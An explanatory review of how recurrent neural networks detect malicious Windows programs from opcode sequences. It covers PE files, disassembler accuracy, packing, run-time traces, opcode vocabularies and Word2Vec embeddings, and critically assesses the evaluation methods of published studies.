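# Detecting malicious Windows programs from their opcode sequences with recurrent neural networks: method and known weaknesses

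## Windows programs, opcodes and the idea of reading code as text

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing data, disabling a machine or spreading to others. One way to detect it is to translate a program back into its machine instructions and train a neural network to classify the program as malicious or not from the order of those instructions. The networks discussed here are recurrent, meaning they process a sequence one element at a time and carry a running summary from each step to the next. Windows is a natural place to study the method because it has the longest continuous record of malware research, as Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*.

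### Inside a program file

Windows uses the Portable Executable (PE) format for programs (.exe files) and for the libraries of code that programs load and share (.dll files). Pietrek (1994) describes the layout in *Peering Inside the PE*. A PE file begins with a small MS-DOS program that prints a message saying the file will not run under MS-DOS. The header follows, and it records the location and size of the code and data, the processor the file is for, and the address where execution begins. The rest of the file consists mainly of sections, which are blocks of code or data. The code is usually in a section named .text, and the starting address usually points there. The format is called portable because different processors use the same layout, although each processor has its own encoding for instructions.

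Each machine instruction orders one small step, such as copying a number or moving to another place in the program. It has an opcode, which names the operation, and usually one or more operands, which say what the operation acts on. A disassembler translates the bytes of the file back into readable lines. Five such lines, which add two numbers and print the result, might look like this:

| Instruction | Opcode | Operands | Effect |
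|---|---|---|---|
| mov eax, 4 | mov | eax, 4 | put the number 4 into eax, one of the processor's small internal stores (registers) |
| add eax, 3 | add | eax, 3 | add 3 to it |
| push eax | push | eax | leave the result where the next function expects it |
| call print_number | call | print_number | run the function that prints a number |
| ret | ret | none | go back to the part of the program that called this one |

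The opcode column alone gives the opcode sequence: mov, add, push, call, ret. Raff and Nicholas explain that researchers discard the operands because full instructions rarely repeat exactly, and many operands are addresses that change whenever a block of code moves to another place in the file. Without its operands, the moved block still matches the original. But discarding operands also loses detail, since a call to a function that prints a number and a call to a function that deletes a file both become "call".

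In research on opcode sequences, "opcode" normally means an instruction's readable name, such as cmp for "compare". This usage is slightly loose, because processors work with numeric codes and cmp covers nine of them. Zak and colleagues (2017), whose work Raff and Nicholas review, found that telling such variants apart improved predictions from statically extracted code.

### Examining a program with and without running it

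Static analysis examines a program without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program, normally inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that its operator can reset afterwards), and records what happens. Raff and Nicholas give several reasons why dynamic analysis can disappoint, even though behaviour seems the better evidence of intent. Malware may detect the virtual machine and behave differently there. Some specimens act only while a particular application is running, or only if a remote server answers, and the server may have gone offline long ago. Forcing the program down every possible path is also impractical, because a program with *b* yes-or-no branches can have up to 2^*b* paths, which is over a million for 20 branches.

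Static analysis avoids the danger and much of the overhead of running a program. Sewak, Sahay and Rathore (2020) call it the more practical choice for production use in *Assessment of the Relative Importance of different hyper-parameters of LSTM*. It has trouble with code that is unreadable on disk, especially in packed files, which keep their real code compressed or encrypted until they run.

An opcode sequence can come from static analysis, in which a disassembler lists the instructions in a file, or from dynamic analysis, in which a trace records the instructions the processor carries out during one run. *Malicious Code Detection* (2021) applies a recurrent network to such traces. The two sequences differ because a single run may skip much of the code and a disassembler can miss instructions that the program conceals.

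### Detection, family classification and signatures

Malware classification covers two tasks. Detection decides whether a file is malicious, in order to protect users. Family classification assigns a file already presumed malicious to a known group, so that analysts don't study the same thing twice. One such group is Conficker, which was prevalent in 2008 and 2009 and went through five major revisions. Because new families keep appearing, Raff and Nicholas argue that tests of a family classifier should include files from families that were not in its training data, with "not in existing families" as the right answer.

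Anti-virus products have long relied on signatures, which are patterns, such as a characteristic string of bytes, that identify one known piece of malware. Lu (2019), in *Malware Detection with LSTM using Opcode Language*, notes that minor changes to a program can change its signature, so a variant that behaves exactly like the original may go undetected. Analysts also cannot write signatures fast enough. According to Raff and Nicholas, an expert often needs around ten hours to characterise one malicious file. They also cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications were unique to a single machine, so a widely used detector will have to classify hundreds of millions of new files. Machine learning can help with these problems if a classifier can learn, from many labelled examples, the features that variants have in common.

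### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test collection holds 1,000 files, 100 malicious and 900 harmless, and a detector flags 90 of the malicious files and 18 of the harmless ones. Its true positive rate, the share of malicious files that it flags, is 90/100, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless files that it flags, is 18/900, or 2%. Its accuracy, the share of all files that it judges correctly, is (90 + 882)/1,000, or 97.2%. A detector that never flagged anything would reach 90% accuracy on the same collection while catching no malware, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader also knows the proportion of malicious files.

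Most detectors produce a score, and their users choose the threshold above which a file counts as malicious. With a stricter threshold, the same detector might flag 70 malicious files and one harmless file, which would lower the true positive rate to 70% and the false positive rate to about 0.1%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this trade-off as the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

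Raff and Nicholas consider AUC well suited to sorting a backlog of files for analysts, who want the malware at the top. On a user's own computer, the false positive rate matters more, because people stop using anti-virus software that keeps blocking legitimate programs. Most studies that emphasise this problem reach false positive rates between 0.1% and 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless files, whereas commercial products have produced fewer than 20 in a test on more than a million files.

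### From counting opcodes to reading them in order

The simplest way to use opcodes is to count them. Bilar (2007), in *Opcodes as predictor for malware*, disassembled 67 malicious programs and compared their opcode frequencies with those of 20 harmless ones combined. The distributions differed significantly, and rare opcodes seemed to be the stronger predictors, explaining between 12% and 63% of the variation in frequency. The samples were small, but the results suggest that opcodes are informative even without their operands.

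Opcode counts don't record order, so the five opcodes in the table above would give the same counts in any arrangement. N-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive elements, keep some of the order. For example, the fragment contains the 2-grams "mov add", "add push", "push call" and "call ret". A classifier then receives the frequency of each n-gram in the file, or only whether it appears.

The method became one of the most popular in malware classification, but it captures only local order. Raff and Nicholas note that a simple function can compile to dozens of instructions and a complicated one to hundreds or thousands, so a run of six covers little of either. Longer runs quickly require much more computation. The 391 opcodes in Lu's vocabulary can form 152,881 pairs and nearly 60 million triples. Faster algorithms have since made it feasible to test runs of up to 8,192 elements, but predictions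 were best at a length of about eight.

Recurrent networks do not use a fixed window. At each step, the network combines the current opcode with its summary of all the earlier ones and passes the updated summary to the next step. In principle, an early instruction can therefore affect the classification thousands of steps later. The usual type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose gates control what the summary keeps and drops.

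### Opcode as word, program as article

Networks of this kind had already worked well on human language, and researchers had reason to try them on programs because code resembles language. Lu compares an instruction to a word, a function (a self-contained routine such as print_number) to a sentence, and the whole program to an article. Instructions in a certain order form a function, as words form a sentence, and functions that call one another form a program, much as sentences in context form an article. Lu keeps only the opcode of each instruction, so the opcode takes the place of the word.

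Treating code as text lets malware detectors use existing language-processing tools such as embeddings, which are short lists of learned numbers that represent words or, here, opcodes. *FlowMalTrans* (2025) extends the analogy by treating the instruction sets of different processors as languages and translating code between them, so that an LSTM trained on code for one processor can classify programs written for others.

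The length of opcode sequences is an obvious difficulty. Sewak and colleagues disassembled 11,084 malicious and 2,819 harmless Windows programs and counted the opcodes in each. The median was 9,884 for the malicious programs and 7,327 for the harmless ones, and the longest program had 286,305. If each opcode were a word, the median programs would be about the length of a long magazine article and the longest would be the length of a very long novel. Raff and Nicholas observe that recurrent networks are hard to train on sequences of more than a few thousand steps. Sewak and colleagues also came to think, from their experiments, that the telling combinations of opcodes often lie far apart.

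Code also contains jumps and calls. A jump sends the processor to another place in the program, often only if some condition holds, and a call sends it to another function and back. A static listing shows instructions in the order they appear in the file, so adjacent instructions may never run one after the other, and instructions that do may be far apart in the listing. Lu argues that jumps and calls make up only a small proportion of instructions, so most of a program runs in the order listed.

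Even if only one opcode in twenty is a jump or call, a program of 10,000 opcodes has 500 places where execution may leave the listed order, and the jumps decide which parts of the program run at all. Raff and Nicholas contrast programs with images, where a pixel relates to its neighbours in much the same way everywhere, while jumps and calls can connect arbitrary regions of a program. One alternative to treating a program as a sequence is to use its control-flow graph, which shows blocks of code and the possible routes between them. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies neural networks designed for graphs to this representation.

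The evidence that opcode order helps is mixed. Sewak and colleagues found that their LSTMs did no better than earlier networks trained on plain opcode counts from the same collection. But those LSTMs did little better than guessing in every configuration, so the result may reflect poor training as much as a weakness of sequences. Lu found that an LSTM outperformed a plain feed-forward network, but used fewer than a tenth as many files.

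### Opcode sequences and API-call sequences

Many of the better-known recurrent malware detectors use the sequence of requests a program makes to Windows instead of its opcodes. To open a file or contact another computer, a program normally calls a function of the Windows application programming interface (API), which may in turn make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Raff and Nicholas describe two influential examples. Pascanu and colleagues (2015) fed high-level events, including API calls, to a recurrent network. Kolosnjaji and colleagues (2016) classified API-call sequences by combining an LSTM with a convolutional network, which picks out short local patterns. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) reviews later LSTM detectors that also use calls recorded at run time.

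Researchers have treated both opcodes and API calls as words in a language. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) mentions one group that trained LSTMs and other models on opcode embeddings and another that adapted BERT, a language model, to API sequences. An analyst can learn something from a single API call that deletes a file, but almost nothing from a single mov or push. One API call may also represent many instructions, although recordings can still contain hundreds of thousands of events.

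API call sequences can be extracted without running the program. According to the *Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Malware Analysis* (2017), disassembled code shows the calls a program could make, while an execution trace shows the calls it did make. In *Delphi Scanner*, Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues (2026) apply a convolutional network to statically extracted API calls and evaluate it on more than 190,000 PE files. Detectors that use API calls describe a program at a different level from those that use opcodes. Two compilers can turn the same source code into noticeably different opcodes that make the same API calls, so accuracy and robustness results for API-call detectors do not carry over to opcode detectors.

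## From file to opcode sequence: disassembly and what it misses

An opcode-sequence detector first runs a program that extracts opcodes from the file, and the neural network receives only that program's output. If the program misses part of the code or decodes data as instructions, no later step can correct the error.

### Three published procedures

Lu uses IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler, to turn each file into a text listing that starts each line with its section name. A script keeps the lines that start with .text and takes the opcode from each. It drops entries such as db, dd and align, which appear in the opcode column but are not instructions. The first two mark stored data, and align marks filler bytes. The filter is easy to apply, but it misses any code in a section with another name.

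Sewak and colleagues use objdump, a free Unix tool, to write a listing for each file, and then extract the opcodes from the listings.

De Andrade, Rocha Filho and colleagues (2025) describe the newest of the three procedures in *FORENSICS*, whose detector has the same name. Their script reads the entry point, the address where the program begins to run, from the PE header. It starts translating there with Capstone, an open-source disassembly library, whereas Lu's procedure starts at the top of the code section. The team checked the script's output against IDA Pro's. In the main test, the detector uses only the first 360 opcodes of each file.

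Disassembly fails on some files and produces no opcodes for others. In their 2020 study, Sewak and colleagues took their malware from Malicia, a research collection of 11,368 malicious PE files, and objdump disassembled 11,084 of them, a loss of 2.5%. At least one in twenty of the malicious listings contained no opcodes, whereas about 95% of the harmless programs had 725 or more. Sewak and colleagues removed the empty files before training, along with malicious files that had fewer than 100 opcodes.

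A year later, Sewak, Sahay and Rathore again used objdump on the same collection for *LSTM Hyper-Parameter Selection for Malware Detection* (2021), but this time they obtained listings for only 9,336 of the 11,368 malicious files and 2,607 of the 2,819 harmless ones. They discarded the rest, 18% of the malware and 8% of the harmless programs.

They do not explain why the first number fell. Leaving out empty listings would not account for the drop of nearly 16%, because at most one in ten of the earlier listings was empty. The opcode count of the longest harmless program also rose from 63,943 to 102,391, although both studies started with 2,819 harmless files. The extraction had probably changed, even though the tool had the same name.

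Test results cover only the files that were successfully disassembled. A detector in daily use also has to handle files that can't be disassembled, which in the 2021 study were more than twice as common among malware as among harmless programs.

### How disassemblers find instructions

Most Windows PCs use x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length and have no markers between them. The meaning of a byte therefore depends on where the previous instruction ended. In 32-bit code, the first two instructions of the example in the previous section, mov eax, 4 and add eax, 3, are normally encoded as the eight hexadecimal bytes B8 04 00 00 00 83 C0 03. A disassembler that starts at the first byte produces the opcode sequence mov, add. If it starts one byte late, it produces add, add, add. Only the last of these is a real instruction, and the disassembler is correctly aligned again from that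 point.

Disassemblers use two main methods to decide where to start and how to continue. Linear sweep, which objdump uses, translates a stretch of code one instruction after another, from start to end. In *SoK*, Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined the source code of nine open-source disassemblers. They explain that linear sweep relies on modern assemblers laying out code without gaps to keep files small. When objdump meets bytes that form no valid instruction, it skips one byte and tries again.

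Linear sweep finds nearly all the code, but it also treats other bytes as code. Compilers sometimes place data among the instructions, such as jump tables, which are lists of addresses that a program chooses from when it has many cases to handle. A linear sweep decodes these tables as if they were instructions, and the last false instruction can include the first bytes of a real one. On x86 processors the sweep tends to return to the correct instruction boundaries, as *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) notes, but the wrong opcodes stay in the sequence.

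Recursive descent starts at the entry point and follows the routes the program could take. Wherever it finds a jump or call with a fixed destination, it continues there as well, so it skips data that no route leads to. It can miss code reached through an indirect jump or call, whose destination the program works out while running, for instance by looking it up in a jump table. No method can determine all such destinations in advance. In tests by Pang and colleagues, recursive descent alone missed 49.35% of the code on average.

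Practical tools therefore add rules of thumb. The most common is to search the gaps for byte patterns that typically open a function and treat each match as a new starting point. This increased code coverage by 31.55% on average, but a false match adds instructions that are not in the program. Recursive tools may also continue past a call to a function that never returns, such as one that ends the program, and decode bytes that are not code.

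### How accurate disassemblers are

To measure these errors, Pang and colleagues compiled 3,788 binaries themselves, 460 of them for Windows, and recorded the location of each real instruction as they built them. They could then calculate a tool's precision, the share of reported instructions that are real, and its recall, the share of real instructions that it reports. The table gives the Windows results for four of the tools. The averages are ranges because the team tested four compiler optimisation settings.

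| Tool | Average precision | Average recall | Lowest precision on one file | Lowest recall on one file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objdump | 97.57–98.96% | 99.97–99.98% | 83.73% | 99.82% |
| IDA Pro | 99.80–99.84% | 99.89–99.98% | 94.20% | 96.44% |
| Ghidra | 99.86–99.88% | 90.40–96.01% | 94.10% | 65.05% |
| BAP | 99.90–99.98% | 70.47–78.95% | 97.45% | 30.24% |

Ghidra and BAP are open-source tools that use recursive descent. Nearly everything they report is real, but they can miss a large part of a program. Objdump misses almost nothing but adds false instructions. Where its average precision was lowest, about 2.4% of the opcodes in a sequence were spurious, and in the worst file more than 16% were. Across the whole test, filler bytes caused 71.7% of objdump's false instructions, and data among the code caused the rest. It did worst on OpenSSL, an encryption library with a lot of data in its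 assembly files.

IDA Pro has the best balance in the table. It labels most of the data and filler in the code section, so Lu's script can remove them. Objdump does not distinguish them from code, so some of the same bytes would enter the sequences of Sewak and colleagues as opcodes. A network trained on listings from one tool may therefore perform differently on listings from another.

These errors are small for ordinary software, and a network that reads thousands of opcodes can probably tolerate them. But Pang and colleagues excluded obfuscated programs, whose code was deliberately made hard to analyse. Malware authors often obfuscate their code, so the figures are close to a best case.

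Even a perfect listing gives the opcodes in file order, not execution order. Starting at the entry point, as FORENSICS does, brings the two orders closer only at the beginning. De Andrade and colleagues do not mention following jumps. In a typical compiled program, the entry point leads to the compiler's start-up code, and the programmer's main function comes later. Some of the 360 opcodes may therefore reflect the compiler more than the program's purpose.

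Jeon and Moon (2020) tried to get closer to the order of execution without running the program. They chose branches at random to approximate a path through the code, according to Parildi, Hatzinakos and Lawryshyn (2021) in *Deep learning-aided runtime opcode-based Windows malware detection*. De Andrade and colleagues point out that this extraction method leaves out indirect branches, which could reduce its accuracy on obfuscated malware.

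### Packed programs

Packing has a much larger effect than ordinary disassembly errors. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short unpacking routine. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, illustrate the simplest case, in which the new file consists of a new header, the unpacking routine and one or more packed sections. When someone runs the file, the routine rebuilds the original program in memory and starts it. Most current packers are more complicated.

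A static disassembler reads the file as it is stored on disk, so it can translate a packed program's unpacking routine but not its original instructions, which are stored compressed. Depending on how the disassembler treats the packed sections, the rest of the sequence is either missing or made up of meaningless opcodes from the compressed data. A procedure that starts at the entry point and keeps a few hundred opcodes may return only the unpacking routine. Two unrelated programs that went through the same packer can then have nearly identical sequences.

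Some malware also differs from copy to copy. Polymorphic malware typically encrypts its body differently each time, while metamorphic malware rewrites its own instructions without changing their effect. De Andrade and colleagues say that both techniques limit static opcode extraction.

Packing was common in their own collection. Of the 13,719 malicious files left after they removed duplicates, 41.77% were packed. The rate ranged from 2.14% in Zwangi, a family that tampers with web browsers, to 66.78% in Koutodoor, a family of trojans. Five of the seven families had rates of at least 33%.

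De Andrade and colleagues nevertheless call FORENSICS resilient to packing, and attribute this to its learning patterns of behaviour from opcode sequences. Their results support part of the claim. The rates imply about 5,730 packed files, and the detector missed only 23 malicious files in total. Even if all 23 were packed, it flagged more than 99% of the packed malware.

The explanation is less convincing than the score. If the first 360 opcodes of a packed file belong to the unpacking routine, they reveal little about what the malware inside does. A network could score equally well by recognising unpacking routines, but it would then raise false alarms on harmless packed programs. *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, by Aghakhani and colleagues, notes that developers also pack harmless applications to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse.

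De Andrade and colleagues give packing rates only for the malware and do not score packed files separately. If few of their harmless files were packed, a detector that treated every packed file as malicious would have raised few false alarms in their test. They also report that FORENSICS flagged all 238 previously unseen malicious files in a set chosen for advanced evasion methods. That set contained no harmless files, so it also cannot show whether FORENSICS flags harmless files just because they are packed.

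Aghakhani and colleagues studied the problem directly, using static classifiers and 392,168 executables labeled as malicious or harmless and as packed or unpacked. The blogger Lucifer9735 lists the main findings in reading notes on the paper. When the harmless files used different packers from the malicious ones, the classifiers learned to associate particular packers with malice. With suitable training data, they could tell packed malware from packed harmless software, but packers absent from that data remained a problem. The researchers also tested six anti-malware products that use machine learning on static features, and concluded that these were detecting packing instead of malice.

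These findings contradict the common assumption that packing makes static machine learning useless, so FORENSICS may well have learned something real about packed malware. But the experiments did not include FORENSICS, and its published results do not rule out the simpler explanation. A convincing test would use harmless and malicious files packed with the same packers, and report the false positive rate for the packed harmless files separately.

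### Recording opcodes at run time

The alternative is a run-time trace. A debugger, a tool for running a program under close control, can log each instruction as it executes. The list is in execution order and contains no data mistaken for code. It also includes code from packed sections if recording continues until the program has unpacked it.

In *Malicious Code Detection*, Acarturk and colleagues ran 141 malicious and 149 harmless programs in a debugger on a Windows XP virtual machine, which they restored to a clean state before each file. Recording stopped when the program halted or had executed 10 million instructions. They left out instructions from the Windows system libraries, since both kinds of program use them, and kept about 339 million instructions from the programs' own code. Unlike the three static procedures, theirs kept the operands as well as the opcodes.

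The work was only partly automatic, because someone had to load a script into the debugger by hand for every file and watch for faults. The team names this as a major limitation, and the method would be hard to use on many thousands of files.

Acarturk and colleagues trained one LSTM on single instructions and another on basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. The instruction model reached 87.51% accuracy with a false positive rate of 18.34%, and the block model reached 99.26% with a false positive rate of 2.62%. The improvement suggests that a few instructions in context are far more informative than one alone.

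These percentages refer to instructions and blocks, not files. The harmless programs averaged about 94,000 recorded blocks each, so at a rate of 2.62% the model would call some 2,500 blocks malicious in a typical one. A usable detector would need a rule for turning such results into one verdict per program, which the team left to future work. They also pooled the blocks from all the files before dividing them into training and test data, so blocks from the same program, including exact repeats from loops, could appear in both. This probably made the test easier.

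Parildi and colleagues classify whole programs by the first 1,000 opcodes each one executes. They started with an existing set of run-time traces, 18,827 from malware but only 731 from harmless software. To correct the imbalance, they collected 10,431 harmless Windows programs and wrote a script that fed them to a debugger one by one.

The script produced traces for 6,405 of the programs and failed on the other 39%. Parildi and colleagues suggest several causes, including missing libraries, forced reboots and commercial programs that resist debugging to protect their code. By comparison, objdump failed on 8% of the harmless files in the 2021 study by Sewak and colleagues. Run-time recording thus has its own selection problem, which here affected ordinary software.

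On an enlarged collection of 26,869 traces, the best LSTM version of the method distinguished malware from harmless software with 97.97% accuracy. A simpler classifier that averaged the opcode embeddings, and so ignored their order, reached 95.04%. Order therefore seems to have helped, though much of the useful information was already in which opcodes appeared and how often. However, most of the malicious traces came from the older dataset and most of the harmless ones from the new script, so differences between the two recording set-ups may have made the classes easier to separate.

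The limit of 1,000 opcodes also weakens the main advantage of running the program. Parildi and colleagues argue that run-time opcodes largely remove the effects of obfuscation. But a packed program runs its unpacking routine first, and a loop that restores even a few thousand bytes can take more than 1,000 instructions. For some packed files, the trace may therefore end before the original program starts.

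Longer traces would reduce this problem, but they take much more time to collect. Parildi and colleagues review earlier work by Carlin, O'Kane and Sezer (2017), who classified run-time opcodes by counting n-grams. Carlin's group achieved an F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, of 99% with 32,000 opcodes per program and 93.8% with 1,000.

Published accuracies do not show whether static or run-time sequences are better overall, because the studies use different files and methods. Vitale, Caballero and colleagues make the same complaint about malware classification in general. They say researchers build labelled collections and extract features in different ways, so it remains unclear how well static and dynamic features complement each other.

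The difference in speed is clearer. De Andrade and colleagues report that FORENSICS takes 8 to 17 milliseconds to classify a file. Parildi and colleagues say the run-time analysis their method depends on takes a great deal of time. In practice, they would hold each new file in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs, while a debugger records its opcodes. They would also combine their model with a signature-based detector to speed up the whole system.

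## Turning opcodes into numbers: vocabularies and embeddings

Disassemblers and debuggers output opcodes as words such as mov and push, but a neural network can calculate only with numbers. A detector therefore needs a vocabulary, which lists the opcodes it distinguishes, and an encoding that represents each one numerically. The network cannot recover information lost in these two steps.

### One sequence in three codes

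The simplest encoding assigns each opcode an integer. Dang, Di Troia and Stamp (2021), in *Malware Classification Using Long Short-Term Memory Models*, number the opcodes in their malware collection in order of frequency. Suppose a vocabulary has five opcodes, numbered mov 1, push 2, call 3, add 4 and ret 5. The sequence from the first section (mov, add, push, call, ret) then becomes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5.

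Integers are compact, but their sizes don't reflect what the opcodes do. A network that multiplies its inputs by weights treats add (4) as twice push (2), and has to learn to ignore an order that came from ranking opcodes by frequency. Some detectors still appear to use integers as direct input, including the convolutional network in *OpCode-Based Malware Classification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques* (2025).

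A one-hot vector avoids the false order. It has one position for each opcode in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the position of the opcode it represents and 0 everywhere else. An embedding replaces this long vector with a few learned numbers. The table shows the same sequence in all three codes, with invented values for the embeddings.

| Opcode | Integer | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
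| mov | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| add | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.6 |
| push | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.4 |
| call | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.6, 0.1 |
| ret | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.4, −0.8 |

Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so they cannot show that some opcodes are related, which Lu considers their largest defect. The vectors are also long. With Lu's 391 opcodes, a program of 10,000 instructions becomes 3.91 million numbers, nearly all of them zero.

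A detector stores the embeddings in a table *E* with one row per opcode and uses the opcode's integer to select the row. Multiplying the one-hot vector by *E* gives the same result. Lu uses 100 numbers per opcode, so *E* holds 39,100 values and the same program becomes one million numbers. In the example, mov and add have similar embeddings, so what the network learns about one partly applies to the other.

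There are two ways to learn the table. Lu learns it beforehand with Word2Vec, a method that does not use the labels "malicious" and "harmless". Sewak and colleagues instead place an embedding layer, with 16 to 129 numbers per opcode, in front of the LSTM. Training adjusts this layer along with the rest of the network, so its values come to reflect whatever helps separate the two classes. Dang and colleagues describe Word2Vec, but they start their embedding layer from random values in each run, which suggests that they trained it with the network. Adding the layer raised their LSTM's accuracy considerably.

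### Choosing a vocabulary

The size of the vocabulary varies widely between studies, as does the reason for leaving opcodes out.

| Detector | Opcodes distinguished | Code | What the vocabulary discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | 391 | one-hot, then Word2Vec | infrequent opcodes |
| Dang and colleagues | 30, plus "other" | integer, then embedding layer in most of the LSTM models | the identity of all less frequent opcodes |
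| Sewak and colleagues | 905 | integer, then embedding layer | opcodes that disappeared when files were dropped |
| FORENSICS | at most 64 per class | one-hot | apparently, opcodes that don't fit in the 64 positions |

Dang and colleagues justify their short list by noting that each omitted opcode makes up less than 0.5% of the total. Together, the omitted opcodes could still add up to much more, since a hundred opcodes at 0.1% each would make up 10%. In *Malware Classification with Word Embedding Features*, Kale, Di Troia and Stamp (2021) make a stronger claim about another collection, that all the opcodes outside the top 31 together account for less than 0.5%. The two papers have two authors in common, so one claim may be a loose version of the other.

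Even a very small share could matter, because Bilar's early study found that rare opcodes were better predictors than common ones. Kale and colleagues tested vocabularies of different sizes on two families of fake anti-virus software. In one typical setting, accuracy was 98.16% with 20 opcodes, 99.66% with 31 and 99.33% with 40, so they chose 31. But the test only separated one kind of malware from another, so it did not show whether rare opcodes help to separate malware from harmless programs.

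How a detector handles rare opcodes also matters. If the sequence is `mov, cpuid, push` and `cpuid` is not in the vocabulary, Dang and colleagues replace it and record `mov, other, push`. Kale and colleagues delete it and record `mov, push`, although those two opcodes are not adjacent in the original sequence.

Sewak and colleagues' vocabulary depended on which files they kept, not on opcode frequency. They dropped the longest files and then removed malicious files at random to balance the two classes, which left 905 of the 1,612 opcodes in the original collection. A vocabulary that depends on the sample needs a rule for opcodes that first appear after training. *Applying Graph Analysis for Unsupervised Fast Malware Fingerprinting* (2025) avoids most of the problem by numbering every known opcode for 32-bit Windows programs in advance.

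Differences between disassemblers may partly explain the gap between 905 and 391. By default, objdump includes the data size in some opcode names, so movb (move one byte) and movl (move four bytes) become separate entries. The false instructions it produces can also add opcodes the program never uses.

FORENSICS has separate networks for malicious and harmless code, and de Andrade and colleagues build a dictionary of opcodes for each. They do not explain why the vectors have 64 positions or what happens to opcodes that don't fit. A possible explanation for the size comes from a related system that classifies malware into families, described in *Lightweight Malware Classification with FORTUNATE* by de Andrade, Rocha Filho and colleagues (2025). Its vectors also have 64 positions, except on a Microsoft collection of nine families, where they have 40, apparently because the family with the smallest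 vocabulary had only 40 different opcodes.

FORENSICS has two dictionaries, but its published pseudocode encodes each file once and passes the result to both networks. If the same position stands for different opcodes in the two dictionaries, one network would receive the wrong sequence. The working program presumably handles this, but the published description lacks the detail needed to reproduce the encoding.

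### How Word2Vec learns from neighbouring opcodes

Word2Vec gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. It moves a window along the sequence and trains a small network to predict missing words, so the correct answers come from the sequence. The window size is the maximum distance at which a neighbouring opcode counts as context. With a window of 1, the context of push in the example is add and call.

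Word2Vec has two versions. CBOW, short for continuous bag of words, predicts an opcode from its context. It averages the vectors of add and call into a vector *h* and calculates a probability for every opcode *w* in the vocabulary:

*P*(*w* | context) = exp(*u*<sub>*w*</sub> · *h*) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*u*<sub>*v*</sub> · *h*)

Here *u*<sub>*w*</sub> is a second learned vector for *w*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If push receives a low probability, training changes the vectors slightly to raise it, and then the window moves to the next opcode. Skip-gram does the reverse, predicting add and call from push. After training, the detector keeps the vectors but does not use the predictions.

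Because CBOW averages the context, it ignores the order of the opcodes within the window, so the LSTM has to learn that order later. Opcodes that appear in similar contexts can also have different effects. For example, jz and jnz both follow comparisons, but they jump under opposite conditions. In their review, de Andrade and colleagues mention a related weakness in work by Jha and colleagues (2020), where opcodes that kept appearing in similar contexts could end up with the same meaning and confuse the classifier.

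Jha and colleagues compared Word2Vec vectors, one-hot vectors and random vectors as inputs to a recurrent network, using 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files. Word2Vec gave the most stable results and the best performance, with an accuracy of 97.8%.

### Lu's comparison of window sizes

Lu trained the detector with both versions of Word2Vec and five window sizes. The table gives the accuracy for detection and for classification into five types of malware and a harmless class.

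| Window | Detection, Skip-gram | Detection, CBOW | Classification, Skip-gram | Classification, CBOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.34% | 96.95% | 92.07% | 89.94% |
| 7 | 96.95% | 96.95% | 91.16% | 91.16% |
| 10 | 97.26% | 97.87% | 92.99% | 94.51% |
| 15 | 97.18% | 97.56% | 91.77% | 90.55% |
| 30 | 95.73% | 95.73% | 91.46% | 92.38% |

Lu concludes that CBOW is generally better and that CBOW with a window of 10 is the best choice. However, the test set held only about 328 files (30% of 1,092), so each file accounts for 0.3 percentage points. The best detection result corresponds to 321 correctly classified files, and the result for CBOW with a window of 7 corresponds to 318.

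A difference of three files, or about one point, could easily be due to chance. All the models classified the same test files, so a fair comparison depends on the files where two models disagree. The most favourable case for Lu's choice is that the better model corrected three errors and made no new ones. If the two models were equally good, three disagreements would still all favour the same model a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³). The split would have to reach six files to none, or 1.8 points, to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

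Some gaps in classification are larger, such as CBOW's 310 correct files with a window of 10 compared with 295 with a window of 5. But its accuracy rises, falls and rises again as the window grows, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of window size. Lu reports a single figure for each setting, whereas Dang and colleagues trained each of their models five times on reshuffled data and found that the accuracy of one unchanged LSTM ranged from 45.82% to 52.12% on 20 families.

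CBOW's advantage is limited to detection, where it matched or beat Skip-gram at every window size. In classification, each scored higher at two window sizes and they tied at one, with Skip-gram slightly ahead on average. Lu chose the best setting by its score on the test files and used it for the later experiments, so the top figures are probably somewhat inflated.

Kale and colleagues compared Word2Vec window sizes on 7,000 malicious files from seven families, using 2,100 of them for testing. With vectors of 31 numbers and a support vector machine (a standard classifier that does not read sequences), windows of 1 and 10 both gave 95% accuracy, while a window of 100 gave 90% or 91%. They trained a separate Word2Vec model for each file and classified the resulting vectors, so their results may not show which window suits an LSTM. The results still suggest that a window of 10 has no special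 advantage.

### What the operands could add

None of the four vocabularies in the earlier table includes operands. Lu acknowledges that operands may differ in revealing ways between malware and harmless files, and leaves their use to future work.

Keeping every operand would make the vocabulary enormous, because full instructions rarely repeat. One compromise is to keep only the names of called functions. *Applying Graph Analysis for Unsupervised Fast Malware Fingerprinting* does this with a dictionary of frequent operating-system calls from 500,000 PE files, and gives all unknown functions the same number. De Andrade and colleagues describe a similar approach by Sung and colleagues (2020), who combined opcodes with API function names. Sung and colleagues' embeddings outperformed one-hot vectors and reached 96.76% accuracy on Microsoft's malware collection.

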